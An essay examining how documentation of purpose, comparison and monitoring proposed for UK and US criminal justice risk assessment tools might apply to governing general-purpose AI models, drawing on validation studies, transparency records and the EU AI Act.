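# Criminal justice risk assessment tools as a precedent for governing the deployment of general-purpose AI

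## Risk assessment tools, general-purpose models and the three requirements

A criminal justice risk assessment tool is a questionnaire or computer program that uses facts about a person to estimate the chance of a future event, usually a new offence. Police, courts, prisons and probation services use these tools to decide whom to release, how closely to supervise someone on probation, or which prisoners need a more secure prison. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, including drafting a letter, writing software and summarising a case file. Researchers who studied risk assessment tools proposed rules about what a public body should know before it relies on one and what it should keep checking afterwards. The question here is whether those rules, proposed for narrow prediction tools, can also govern general-purpose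 models.

Criminal justice risk assessment has had longer to develop than general-purpose AI. In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, studied the records of about 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He gave each man a point for every favourable factor out of 21, then tabulated how often men with each total violated parole. American practice was slow to adopt this statistical approach. According to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained*, risk assessment has been part of the US system since at least the 1930s, but for decades it relied mainly on the judgement of a psychologist, social worker or probation officer.

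Two American tools now dominate the research. COMPAS, a commercial product from Northpointe (now Equivant), scores people from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The Public Safety Assessment, from the foundation that is now Arnold Ventures, uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charges and record to estimate before trial how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again.

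England and Wales have several related tools. The Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS) dates from 1996, the Offender Assessment System (OASys) from 2001 and the Risk of Serious Recidivism score (RSR) from 2014. Staff also assign a Risk of Serious Harm level, using their judgement rather than a calculation.

### How a reoffending score is made

Analysts start from a recorded outcome. His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) predicts "proven reoffending". The March 2026 version of HMPPS's *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020* (2020) defines this as a new offence that leads to a sanction and that the person commits within two years of release, of starting a community sentence, or of the assessment. Philip Howard, who heads risk assessment data science at the Ministry of Justice, said on a podcast quoted in Statewatch's *UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily* that analysts join prison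 and probation caseload records to the Police National Computer, then check the police records later to see who reoffended. Offences that nobody reports or that the police never solve do not count as reoffending in this data.

The analysts then look for facts that were more common among people who reoffended. Static factors, such as age at conviction, type of offence and length of criminal record, cannot be deliberately changed by a person during a sentence. Dynamic factors, such as housing, work, drug use, temper and attitudes, can change. OGRS uses only static factors, so staff can produce a score even when a fuller assessment is not possible (Francis, Humphreys and colleagues, 2009, *OGRS 3*). The part of RSR that covers non-sexual violence has a short static version and a longer one with dynamic factors. A practitioner must complete a full OASys assessment to use the longer version.

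A regression, a standard statistical method, gives each factor a weight. In the common logistic form the tool adds the weighted factors to a constant to get a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

In an invented example, a person whose total is −0.85 has a predicted chance of reoffending of about 30%, and one more factor with a weight of 0.5 raises it to about 41%. The same factor added to a total of −4 raises the prediction only from 1.8% to 2.9%. The weights come entirely from other people's histories. A score of 30% means that about 30 in 100 people with similar answers reoffended, and the calculation cannot distinguish those 30 from the other 70.

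HMPPS then sorts the percentages into bands, and the cut-offs depend heavily on the offence. Its newest predictors, which replaced older ones such as RSR, include one for serious offences and another for all kinds of violence.

| Band | Combined Serious Reoffending Predictor, two-year chance | Violent Reoffending Predictor, two-year chance |
|---|---|---|
| Low | under 1% | 0–29% |
| Medium | 1–2.99% | 30–59% |
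| High | 3–6.89% | 60–79% |
| Very high | 6.9% and above | 80–99% |

A person with a 5% chance of a serious offence is therefore "high" risk, although 95 in 100 such people will have no proven serious offence in the two years. HMPPS justifies the low cut-off on the grounds that serious offences are rare. The average score across its community caseload in June 2023 was about 1.6%, and most people scored below that because a small group with much higher scores raised the average.

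A probation practitioner makes the final decision, using the score as a starting point. The practitioner weighs the risk and protective factors in the individual case, considers how soon harm might happen, and then assigns a Risk of Serious Harm level of low, medium, high or very high. That level helps to decide how much supervision and control the person being assessed receives. Practitioners do much of this work using the OASys form. Prison Reform Trust (2025), a charity, describes OASys as a tool of structured professional judgement, meaning that it contains statistical scores but is mainly meant to help staff organise their thinking. Statistics may be starting to play a larger part. Clinks' *Probation reforms* lists greater use of statistical predictors among the changes ministers are making to cope with probation caseloads.

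### What counts as a good score

Once a service has set a cutoff between "high" and "low" risk, its tool can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a person rated high risk who does not reoffend, and a false negative is a person rated low risk who does. The expected number of each depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of the whole group that reoffends.

How often a tool's warnings are correct depends on the base rate, the share of the group who will reoffend, more than people tend to expect. An imaginary tool might flag 80% of the people who will reoffend and clear 80% of those who will not. In a group of 1,000 where 500 reoffend, it flags 500 people, of whom 400 reoffend. In a group of 1,000 where only 20 reoffend, it flags 212 people, of whom 16 reoffend. The tool is equally accurate in both groups, but more than nine in ten of its warnings in the second group are false.

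Simple accuracy is little help here. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, campaign groups and university laboratories, illustrates this in its 2019 *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. If 1% of people will commit a violent crime, a model that predicts nobody will is 99% accurate but useless.

Researchers mostly rely on two other measures. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted rates match actual rates. If a tool is well calibrated, about 30% of the people with scores of 30% reoffend. A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every score ruins the calibration but leaves the AUC unchanged, because the ranking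 is the same. Giving everyone the base rate as their score makes calibration perfect across the whole group but reduces the AUC to 0.5. Analysts at the Ministry of Justice therefore checked both when they re-examined the English and Welsh predictors. Craik, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Revalidation*, used a measure similar to the AUC that also takes account of how soon people reoffend.

None of these measures determines where the cut-off should be. *Algorithmic risk assessment tools in criminal justice*, written evidence to Parliament from Douglas, Davies and colleagues at Oxford, compares two uses. Suppose a court is deciding whether to detain someone who has already served a proportionate sentence. A false positive would mean detention beyond what the crime deserved, so the court should want very few of them. At a parole hearing, a false positive keeps a person in prison within a proportionate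 sentence, and avoiding false negatives may matter more. The same tool with the same cut-off could therefore be right for one decision and wrong for the other. The practical reason for a written purpose is that without one, nobody can tell which errors the tool's owners should avoid.

### How a general-purpose model reaches its users

The developer of a tool or model is whoever builds it, and the deployer is whoever uses it on real cases. Ministry of Justice analysts build the English and Welsh predictors, and HMPPS, an agency of the same ministry, uses them.

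The distance is usually much greater with a general-purpose model. A developer trains a model on a large amount of text and other data, tests it, and releases it, generally with a system card, a document that describes the tests, the model's limits and its safeguards. Some people use the model directly in the developer's chat application. Software companies pay to access it through a programming interface and build it into products, adding their own instructions, data and restrictions. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without further contact with the developer.

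Suppose a probation service buys a program that turns recorded interviews into written notes. The service is the deployer. The vendor developed the program but not the model inside it. The model's developer tested it on many tasks, but quite possibly not on probation interviews, and may never learn that a probation officer is relying on it.

General-purpose models differ from risk tools in several ways, most plainly in the number of tasks they perform. Because the Combined Serious Reoffending Predictor has one clearly defined task, HMPPS can warn its staff that the tool does not cover child neglect or extremist offending and is an unsuitable starting point for assessing either. A developer can forbid particular uses of a general-purpose model and test many others, but it cannot list everything its customers will try.

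Risk assessment tools also produce outputs that are easier to check. A predicted percentage can be compared with conviction records two years later. When a general-purpose model writes up an interview, the notes can omit a threat, get a date wrong, or make a nervous man sound hostile, and no national database records such errors. AUC and calibration cannot be calculated until someone defines a narrower task and decides what counts as a correct answer.

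The third version of OGRS came out in 2009 and was still in use when Craik and colleagues published their evaluation in 2024, which used data on people who were in the system in 2018. Evidence that arrives six years late still has some value if the tool has not changed. Developers of general-purpose models commonly release a successor within months, so a two-year follow-up like the one HMPPS uses could easily finish after the model was no longer in use.

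Private ownership distinguishes general-purpose models from risk assessment tools less than it first appears to. COMPAS is a private product, and the Metropolitan Police told Parliament that some of its suppliers were reluctant to share information, citing commercial confidentiality. But a company that sells a reoffending score to courts knows what its customers want it for, while the developer of a general-purpose model may not.

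### The three requirements

These rules come from a survey by three Cambridge researchers. In *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools*, Zilka, Sargeant and Weller (2022) reviewed the tools used at each stage of the UK criminal justice system, from patrol planning to probation, and found that basic information about them was hard to obtain. Their entry on OGRS illustrates this difficulty. They described the fourth version of the scale and noted that the third might still be in use, but according to Craik and colleagues, the fourth was never put into service.

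They therefore called for better documentation of three things: a tool's intended goal, how the tool will achieve that goal compared to other options, and how its owners will monitor it in deployment.

For the requirement about purpose, Zilka and colleagues want the goal to be measurable and specific enough to justify collecting the data. They found the aim "more effective decision making" in one police force's evidence. That aim does not meet the standard unless the force also explains how it would know that decisions had improved.

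Comparison matters because a tool's faults alone show little about whether it is worth using. A score that wrongly labels many people might still do better than the officer who would otherwise guess, or it might do worse than a short, free checklist. A tool's comparator is the alternative it is judged against, and the choice of comparator can decide whether the tool is judged favorably.

Monitoring can detect problems that arise only after a tool is launched. For instance, a score based on arrest records changes its meaning when police practice changes. Zilka and colleagues give the example of a court tool that counts prior arrests and implicitly assumes that a person's chance of arrest does not depend on where they live. If a police force adopts software that sends more patrols to certain streets, that assumption fails and the court's tool becomes less reliable, even though the tool itself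 has not changed.

They end with two proposals for putting this into practice. The first is a clear governance structure, in which an appropriate body helps agencies choose or build tools and makes sure the tools are tested before deployment. The second is that agencies should publish test results unless security prevents it, and let outsiders, such as academic teams, examine the systems wherever possible. The argument for a central body is that the people now responsible for checking tools often lack the data, skill or time to do it. Individual officers are supposed to challenge a tool's output, local managers to confirm that the tool is free of bias, and committees of volunteers to judge its ethics.

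The three requirements are thinly specified. They take up one sentence of the paper's abstract, and the body of the paper discusses seven broader design principles without turning the three into a test that a tool could pass or fail. The survey of documents is good evidence that information was missing, but it could not show whether supplying that information would lead to better decisions.

### Others who asked for similar things

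The Partnership on AI had proposed similar requirements three years earlier, when it published ten for American jurisdictions, with the emphasis on detention before trial. Several concern statistics, for example that training data must measure what the tool is meant to predict. Others require that the people who use the scores be trained and that the tool show how uncertain its predictions are. The last four deal with governance. Policymakers, not toolmakers, must set the goals and the risk thresholds; designs and training data must be open to outside researchers; defendants must be able to see and contest the information behind their scores; and each jurisdiction must take responsibility for evaluation, monitoring and audit after deployment. The Partnership concluded that no existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten requirements. Even so, Arnold Ventures, the organisation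 behind one of the best-known tools, expressed its agreement with the principles in a *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019).

The Partnership on AI went further than the Cambridge group on comparison. It distinguished four possible baselines: perfect fairness, the greatest fairness that the available data allow, the current process with its human decision-makers, and other possible reforms of the system. It preferred the last wherever a jurisdiction is free to use it. Douglas and colleagues asked for a narrower comparison, with the best available alternative means of *assessing risk*, whether or not an algorithm is involved. Under their approach, a tool that predicts who will miss a court date would be compared with a judge's opinion or a simpler score. Under the Partnership's, the alternatives would include giving defendants transport to the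 court, which would make the prediction less necessary. A tool could easily be better than other ways of assessing risk but worse than a reform of this kind.

The Partnership on AI also argued that validating a tool in one context provides little evidence of whether it is valid in another. A score that works before trial in one jurisdiction may fail after conviction or in another jurisdiction. Validating a reoffending score therefore takes a handful of separate studies. A general-purpose model has an indefinite number of uses, so validating it requires either an indefinite number of studies or a decision about which uses warrant one.

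The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee reached a similar conclusion in its March 2022 report *Technology Rules?*, which covered advanced technology across the justice system, including facial recognition. According to UK Parliament's *Police use of advanced technologies must not undermine human rights* (2022), the committee called for a mandatory register of algorithms and a national body to set scientific standards and certify each new tool before use. *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies* (2022), a summary from the Society for Computers and Law, reports that the committee also wanted a new impact assessment each time an organisation used a tool in a new context or for a new purpose, with regular updates and public access. Because this duty depends on how a tool is used, it could in principle apply to a language model with many uses as readily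 as to OGRS.

The government declined. Replying for it in the Lords that November, the Home Office minister Lord Sharpe of Epsom said ministers were "not presently persuaded" by the overall recommendations (Hansard, *Technology Rules*, 2022). He argued that fixed rules on transparency might restrict what the public learned and turn disclosure into a tick-box exercise, and that certification might create false confidence and suppliers might game it. He also argued that whether a use is necessary and proportionate depends on the facts of that use, so the organisation deploying the technology has to make the judgement and answer for it.

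That last argument is somewhat persuasive, and more so for a general-purpose model than for a reoffending score, because a certificate for the model would reveal little about any one of its uses. But it leaves evaluation to police forces that, on the committee's evidence, lacked both the resources and the expertise to assess what they were buying. Lord Sharpe answered that forces could draw on the police chief scientific adviser and on guidance from bodies such as the College of Policing. On openness, he pointed to the algorithmic transparency standard, a government template for describing such tools in public. Several forces and the Home Office were then trying it out, and he did not propose to make it compulsory.

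## What public records say about purpose

Zilka and colleagues based their 2022 survey mostly on government websites, official reports, academic articles, news stories and replies to freedom of information requests, but they also talked to police officers. A public body must answer a freedom of information request with the information it holds unless an exemption applies. The survey follows a case from police decisions about where to patrol, which crimes to investigate and whom to charge, through prosecution and the courts, to prison and probation. The researchers found at least one tool at almost every stage. One exception was the Crown Prosecution Service, whose lawyers made charging decisions without algorithmic help. There was no official list to check the survey against, so the researchers called their examples representative rather than complete.

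Even where the survey found information about a tool, there was often too little to evaluate it. The survey did not count how many tools lacked a stated aim, so it cannot show how common this was, and its examples vary a good deal. Kent Police's Evidence-Based Investigative Tool had a clear aim, to predict whether an investigation into a minor assault or public order offence would succeed. An officer answered eight questions, and the software recommended investigating further, closing the case unless new evidence appeared, or asking a supervisor. Kent Police could test the predictions by investigating a sample of the cases the software would have closed.

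The Metropolitan Police's gangs violence matrix had broader aims: "to reduce gang-related violence", to safeguard people whom gangs exploit and to prevent young deaths. Each person on it had two red, amber or green scores, one for the likelihood of doing harm and one for the likelihood of suffering it. The aims don't specify what an officer should do about a young man who is red on both. Violence in London can also fall for many reasons, so a fall would not by itself show that the matrix had worked.

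Police forces could learn little from tools that had failed elsewhere. A force could introduce a tool without a pilot, and many forces tried tools and dropped them without publishing the results. Kent Police and the Metropolitan Police both stopped using PredPol, an American program that predicts where crime will happen.

### Turning an aim into a test

Avon and Somerset Police told Parliament that they used analytics and dashboards to support "more effective decision making" and to improve their understanding of demand, risk and threat. The force measured only whether its staff liked the software. It reported that they did, but officers can like a dashboard without making better decisions.

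One of the force's tools gave people an offender score from 0 to 100, which combined the likelihood of an offence with the harm it would do. This score is hard to check because someone likely to shoplift and someone with a small chance of committing murder could receive the same score, and no single outcome would show that it was right.

A purpose that could be tested would have to settle five things. The details below are invented.

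| Element | A testable version |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which people the offender management team visits each month |
| Population | Adults in the force area with a conviction in the past three years |
| Outcome | A charge for a violent offence causing injury within 12 months of the score |
| Threshold | The 300 highest scores, because the team has time for 300 people |
| Measure of success | The list contains at least 20% more of the people later charged than a list of 300 chosen by experienced officers |

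If the officers' list contained 50 of the people later charged, the tool's list would need to contain 60. The force would have to make this comparison before the visits began, because a visit that prevented an offence would make a correct prediction look like a mistake. The comparison tests only the choice of names, so if the force's real aim is fewer injuries, it also has to find out whether the visits reduce them.

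If a tool's purpose is written this way, the public can see when the tool fails to meet it, a risk the tool's owner doesn't face with a purpose like "more effective decision making."

### The UK's transparency records

In 2022 Lord Sharpe had not proposed making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard compulsory, but fifteen months later, in February 2024, the government made it compulsory for central departments. The standard is a template that a public body fills in for each tool and publishes on GOV.UK. It starts with a short summary for the general public. Longer sections then cover who owns the tool, its scope and expected benefits, the process it replaced, the alternatives considered, how staff use it, how people can appeal, how the model works and performs, what data it uses, and its risks. According to the guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), most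 teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have gathered the information.

The duty covers ministries, other government departments, and agencies that serve or regularly deal with the public. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) names the prison and probation service as an example. A tool needs a record if it is at least at the pilot stage and either significantly influences decisions that affect the public or interacts directly with the public. The policy's examples of tools in scope include a score for the risk of harm associated with a detainee. The standard is only a recommendation for police forces, so Avon and Somerset would still not have to publish anything.

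Departments may leave out of a record any detail they would withhold under freedom of information law, for instance because it would help people game the tool or would endanger national security. Under the policy, they are expected to withhold a whole record only rarely and to cite commercial confidentiality sparingly, on the grounds that companies selling to the state should accept this much openness.

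Making publication mandatory greatly increased the number of records. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) put the total at 59 in May 2025, with 53 of them published in the previous 12 months. About two and a half years of mostly voluntary publication had therefore produced six. By August 2026, Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* listed 136 records from 73 public bodies. Nobody has published how many tools ought to have a record, so 136 could be most of them or a small part. In February 2026, a parliamentary question asked whether the government kept a register of its AI systems. The minister's answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), pointed to these records and their phased introduction.

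A completed record can describe a tool's purpose and use in detail. HMPPS's *Violence in Prisons Estimator*, published in April 2025, describes a model that uses a prisoner's age and history of assaults in custody to estimate how many violent incidents the prisoner will be involved in over the next year. An estimate of 2 means that prisoners with a similar profile were involved in an average of two incidents. Staff previously had to count incidents by hand across several screens and often lacked time to do it for everyone. HMPPS considered giving them a simple assault rate instead but found the model more accurate. HMPPS checks the data and estimates every month, and every 18 months it reviews the model, surveys users and decides whether to retire it.

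This is far better than what the Cambridge researchers could find in 2022 and addresses all three of their requirements, but it doesn't fully cover the five elements above. HMPPS gives a population and an outcome, but it describes the outcome both as violence that people "perpetrate" and as incidents they are "involved in", which might include being attacked. It states no threshold at which staff should act and no result that would count as success. It reports that the model "significantly outperforms" the assault rate but gives no figures. The Prison Reform Trust similarly complained that HMPPS calls its bias testing thorough without publishing the analysis.

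The decision the tool informs is the least settled of the five. Under "scope", HMPPS lists two tasks: finding prisoners who might benefit from support, and assessing new arrivals. Later, in describing how staff use the tool, it adds that the estimates also feed the program that recommends how secure a prison someone needs. In the year to November 2024, staff used that program for about 50,000 first decisions and 83,000 reviews. A human makes each decision and also considers other evidence. But an error that leads to an unnecessary conversation about support is much less serious than one that helps send a prisoner to a higher-security prison. HMPPS's list of the main risks includes people using the model for tasks it was not designed for.

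### OASys and the information requests

OASys is the country's main reoffending assessment and matters to many more decisions, but it appears to have no transparency record, and neither do OGRS or RSR. HMPPS has already published other records, including *Key Work quality assurance automation*, for a program that grades prison staff's case notes. When the Prison Reform Trust described the service's tools to a parliamentary committee in September 2025, it could cite a transparency record for the violence estimator but had to rely on the Cambridge survey for OASys. The missing records do not prove that HMPPS has broken the rules, because agencies like it come in the second phase of the rollout.

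Much of what is public about OASys's present use comes from requests by Statewatch, a civil liberties group. In its reply, the Ministry of Justice (2025) reported that the database held 7,090,636 assessments in January 2025, including unfinished ones, and that staff had completed 476,474 over the previous year. Statewatch had quoted an official statement from 2014 that the database then held nearly seven million. At the current rate, staff would have added almost five million since then, so the service has presumably deleted or archived a great many, but the ministry did not explain the discrepancy in its letter.

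The Ministry sent Statewatch a blank OASys form and links to published research, but withheld the manual that tells staff how to complete it. It argued that people who knew the exact criteria might shape their answers to get a lower score. That worry is reasonable for questions on attitudes or temper, which depend partly on an interview, but not for age or past convictions. The Ministry also withheld its plans for OASys's replacement because policy on it was still being formed.

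Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* quotes the system's official purpose, which is to identify needs related to offending and assess the risk of harm so that staff can draw up a plan for the sentence. The article lists bail, sentencing, the type of prison and access to education among the decisions that the scores inform. The official purpose does not distinguish between these decisions, although they call for different balances between false positives and false negatives.

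The same article shows how hard it is for outsiders to work out how a tool functions. It describes OASys as a system that "learns" from its inputs and adapts the way it functions, and Computer Weekly's *UK MoJ crime prediction algorithms raise serious concerns* repeats the description. The Ministry's own researchers, however, describe the predictors inside OASys as logistic regressions, whose weights stay the same until an analyst changes them. A transparency record could clear up this kind of confusion because it has a field for the type of model.

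Statewatch also collected evidence about OASys that no official document would contain, even one that stated the tool's purpose perfectly. Prisoners told its researchers that assessors had recorded the wrong offence, attributed a co-defendant's details to them, or labelled them as gang members without evidence. One man said he suffered for challenging his score. These individual accounts cannot show how often such errors occur, but the Prison Reform Trust, which runs an advice service for prisoners, independently reports that staff copy inaccurate information from one OASys report to the next, which makes the original mistake hard to trace.

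### The homicide prediction project

Statewatch's other requests concerned a project whose purpose was disputed. In November 2023 the Ministry of Justice (2023) described its "Homicide Prediction Project" as a pilot that would look for characteristics associated with killing, test newer statistical techniques and find out whether police records improved the predictions. It said the work was "for research purposes only" and would not affect any individual's case, and that it had no plans to give the predictions to police forces.

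The letter then listed three questions, including whether the evidence supported replacing logistic regression and whether predicting serious violence required local police data. This is a better statement of purpose than most in the Cambridge survey, because the answer to either of these questions could be no.

When asked in September 2024 to confirm the project's purpose and future uses, the Ministry of Justice (2024) refused, saying that too little had changed since its last reply. It also said it had carried out no internal reviews of the project, which was then less than three months from its planned end.

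In April 2025 Statewatch published the documents it had obtained and called on the Ministry to stop the project. Statewatch pointed out that the documents contained the phrase "future operationalisation", which is hard to reconcile with a research-only project. They also listed data on mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability, which the Ministry expected to be strongly predictive. The Ministry told Computer Weekly that it would not develop an operational predictive tool from the project, though the findings might inform work on other tools.

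The Ministry published its results that December. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) traces the project to a request from the Prime Minister in 2021. For nine years, the researchers followed 274,811 people with convictions, 4.2% of whom were convicted of a serious violent offence in that time. The title no longer mentions homicide. Rarer events are harder to predict, which is a statistical reason for widening the outcome. England and Wales have about 600 homicides a year but, on the researchers' estimate, more than 4,600 convictions for homicide or similar violence.

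The researchers found no evidence that local police data significantly improved the Ministry's predictions, although they had too little of it to test many of their ideas. They recommended adding behaviour in prison to future predictors and considering a newer kind of model already used in the violence estimator.

Both descriptions of the project were partly right. It was research, and the Ministry reports no decision about any individual that used its predictions. But it was meant to improve the scores that probation officers will use, and the 2023 letter had ruled out only "direct" operational changes. Statewatch overstated what the Ministry had built when it warned of a murder prediction tool, but it had good reason to suspect that the work would influence practice.

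The published documents do not settle whose data the Ministry used. According to Statewatch, the agreement with Greater Manchester Police covered data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims and witnesses. The Ministry insists that it used data only on people with at least one conviction. Setchi and colleagues had local police data from two forces on about 8.7% of their group, or roughly 24,000 people in total. The figures may differ because Statewatch's counts the people whose data the force could share, while the 24,000 counts those the analysts matched. Someone with access to the data could settle the matter quickly.

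### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

European law gives a written purpose much more weight. The EU AI Act regulates most AI systems according to their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality. It lists assessing someone's risk of reoffending on behalf of a law enforcement authority as a high-risk use, and it counts bodies that carry out criminal penalties as law enforcement authorities. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, document it and make human oversight possible. The provider would have almost none of these duties if it sold much the same software to predict which library books will be returned late.

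This approach works well for a product with one use. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, and it did not fit language models. A developer could truthfully describe its model as a general assistant, which is not on any list of high-risk uses, even if a customer then built a parole tool on it. Treating every such model as high-risk because of its possible uses would have subjected recipe assistants to the rules for parole tools. Legislators therefore wrote a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which bases developers' duties on how wide a range of tasks a model can perform and adds further duties for the most powerful models.

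The EU AI Act still applies a purpose test to systems built with general-purpose models. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose legally becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Its duties for listed high-risk uses, such as reoffending scores, were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments agreed that year, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed them to 2 December 2027. The amendments also delayed the duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. None of these duties bind HMPPS, which is outside the EU.

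### What developers write about intended use

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models requires a developer to record its model's intended tasks, the kinds of system the model can go into, and its acceptable use policy. Companies that build on the model receive this information and regulators can demand a fuller version, but the public has no right to see either. Developers of open models below the most powerful tier are largely exempt. The form in the EU's voluntary code of practice lets a developer describe either the intended uses or the restricted ones, which suggests that a full list of intended uses is impossible.

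California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The report must include the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The law does not set a standard for how specific these entries must be, so listing the intended uses as "writing, coding and research" would probably comply.

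Developers' own documents suggest that entries are usually broad. In its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google recommended the model for advanced coding, work with long documents, and agents that carry out tasks in several steps, and referred readers to a policy on prohibited uses. The recommendations describe the model's abilities, so a probation service could learn from them that the model might handle a long case file, but not whether Google had considered that use.

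OpenAI's Model Spec, a behaviour specification first published in 2024, describes how the company wants its models to respond, including whose instructions take priority when a business and its customer want different things, what to refuse, and how to express uncertainty. It does not name the decisions that a model should inform, but outsiders can test a model on any task by writing a request that the document covers and comparing the answer with what OpenAI said it wanted.

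Usage policies can be even more specific. Anthropic's policy forbids customers from using Claude to make decisions about parole or sentencing. This is about as clear as HMPPS's warning that its serious reoffending score does not cover child neglect, even though Claude was not designed for criminal justice.

### Does a general-purpose model have a purpose to record?

The first of the three requirements may still apply to general-purpose AI, but a single entry for a whole model seems unable to meet it. A purpose that covers poetry, software and case notes excludes nothing, so a record of it would be as uninformative as "more effective decision making". None of the five elements in the table above can be filled in for Gemini or Claude as such.

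The objection is much weaker if the developer and the deployer divide the work. The developer can state which uses it permits, which it forbids and how the model should behave. The deployer can then write a purpose for each use, even one the developer did not foresee. For example, the probation service in the previous section buys a program that turns interviews into notes. The decision is what goes on the case record, and the population is people under supervision whose interviews staff record. The outcome might be a missing or distorted statement about a threat, a victim or an address. The service could require an officer to check every statement on these subjects against the recording, and call the program a success if its notes contained fewer of these errors than notes officers wrote themselves.

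The British standard's *Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* already emphasises the use rather than the technology, and it includes language models that summarise submissions from the public before an official makes a decision. In 2025, the Government Digital Service adapted the template to suit models that departments buy ready-made.

Two features of the standard fit general-purpose models badly. It is built around one record per tool, which suits the violence estimator but could put a dozen unrelated uses of an office assistant into one vague entry. The policy also exempts ad hoc use, and its example is civil servants using Microsoft Copilot to transcribe and summarise their meetings. The exemption is sensible for a meeting about budgets, but a probation officer could use the same assistant, on the same licence, to summarise an interview before choosing a risk level, without anyone having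 decided to deploy a tool for that purpose. The reply to the objection works only if the deployer knows there is a use to record.

A recorded purpose also does not guarantee that practice will follow it. The Dutch reoffending tool OxRec was listed in a public register and still went wrong. For the violence estimator, HMPPS relies on ordinary line management to ensure that staff follow the guidance, and it publishes no findings on whether they do. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service examined how far the transparency records improve public understanding and trust, not whether the records are accurate.

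Even the developer of a general-purpose model may be unable to check what it is used for. Anthropic can look for signs of forbidden uses in the traffic through its own service. A developer that has published its model's weights has no such traffic, and cannot tell whether a copy on a prison's server is being used to draft letters or to rank prisoners for release.

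## Studies of predictive accuracy

Researchers with the right records can check a tool's predictions if its documents name the outcome it predicts. In a validation study, they score a group of people leaving court or prison on the facts available that day, wait a year or two, and compare the scores with new arrests or convictions. The method is simple but slow. For the latest published revalidation of the English and Welsh predictors, Craik and colleagues studied 81,258 people who started a community sentence or left prison on licence in the second half of 2018. They followed each person for two years, allowed about two more years for the courts to finish their cases, and took the conviction records in November 2022.

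The researchers chose 2018 partly to keep the pandemic from affecting the data. But everyone's follow-up still extended at least three months past the first lockdown of March 2020, which may have slightly reduced the number of recorded offences.

### What the reviews found

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, bring together the main reviews of validation studies, most of them American. Desmarais and colleagues (2021) covered six tools that courts use before trial, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Fazel and colleagues (2022) covered nine sentencing tools and found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. Including smaller studies widened the range to 0.42–0.82, but chance affects their results more, so the larger studies are the better guide.

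The better tools in these reviews help distinguish higher-risk groups from lower-risk ones. But across random pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not, even a tool with an AUC of 0.70 gives the person who reoffended the lower score three times out of ten.

Very few of the studies reported calibration, so a judge who sees a score of 80% often cannot tell whether the actual rate of offending is closer to 50%. Douglas and colleagues report that in most uses, fewer than half of the people rated high risk later offend, while about 9% of those rated low risk typically do.

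More advanced statistics may not improve accuracy much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. One possible reason is that risk tools use a short list of facts, such as age and criminal record, while machine learning helps most with rich data such as text or video.

### The English and Welsh figures

Craik and colleagues did report calibration. Their measure of ranking, the C-index, reads like an AUC.

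| Predictor | Outcome within two years | Predicted | Actual | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGRS, version 3 | Any proven reoffending | 50.3% | 46.5% | 0.74 |
| OASys Violence Predictor, version 1 | Any non-sexual violence | 36.9% | 36.7% | 0.71 |
| RSR | Serious violence or sexual offending | 1.8% | 2.2% | 0.75 |
| OASys Sexual Predictor, contact offences | Contact sexual offence, men with a sexual offending history | 1.1% | 2.2% | 0.68 |
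| OASys Sexual Predictor, images | Offence involving indecent images of children, same men | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.86 |

OGRS performed well for a formula that analysts had fitted to data on people from early 2002. The two sexual offending predictors did not perform well. Both predicted far fewer offences than the courts recorded, and the C-index of the contact version had fallen from the 0.76 reported in research published in 2021. After the validation study found this fault, the Ministry of Justice commissioned a second study to find the cause. It kept the old version in use for a short period while it prepared the new one, and by early 2025 it had reported updating its tool.

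RSR's good overall figure is easy to misread. Multiplying out the results for each band gives an estimate of how many people in it were later convicted of a serious offence. About 13,200 people scored 3% or more, and roughly 750 of them had such a conviction, so about 94% did not. Another 960 or so of those convicted had scored below 3%, which at the time put them in the lowest band that staff saw. More than half of the serious reoffenders therefore came from the lowest band, because it held so many people.

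The revalidation also allows a rough estimate of how much a full OASys assessment adds to prediction. Among people who had one, OGRS, which needs only age, sex, offence and record, had a C-index of 0.711. A newer predictor that also used OASys answers about things such as housing, drugs and attitudes reached 0.717. For serious violence the gain was larger, from 0.737 to 0.751. These gains are small for a long interview, but staff also use OASys to plan what help someone needs, and the C-index does not measure how useful it is for that.

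### Results by sex and ethnic group

The technical appendix breaks these figures down. The predicted rates below come from adding each published gap back to the actual rate.

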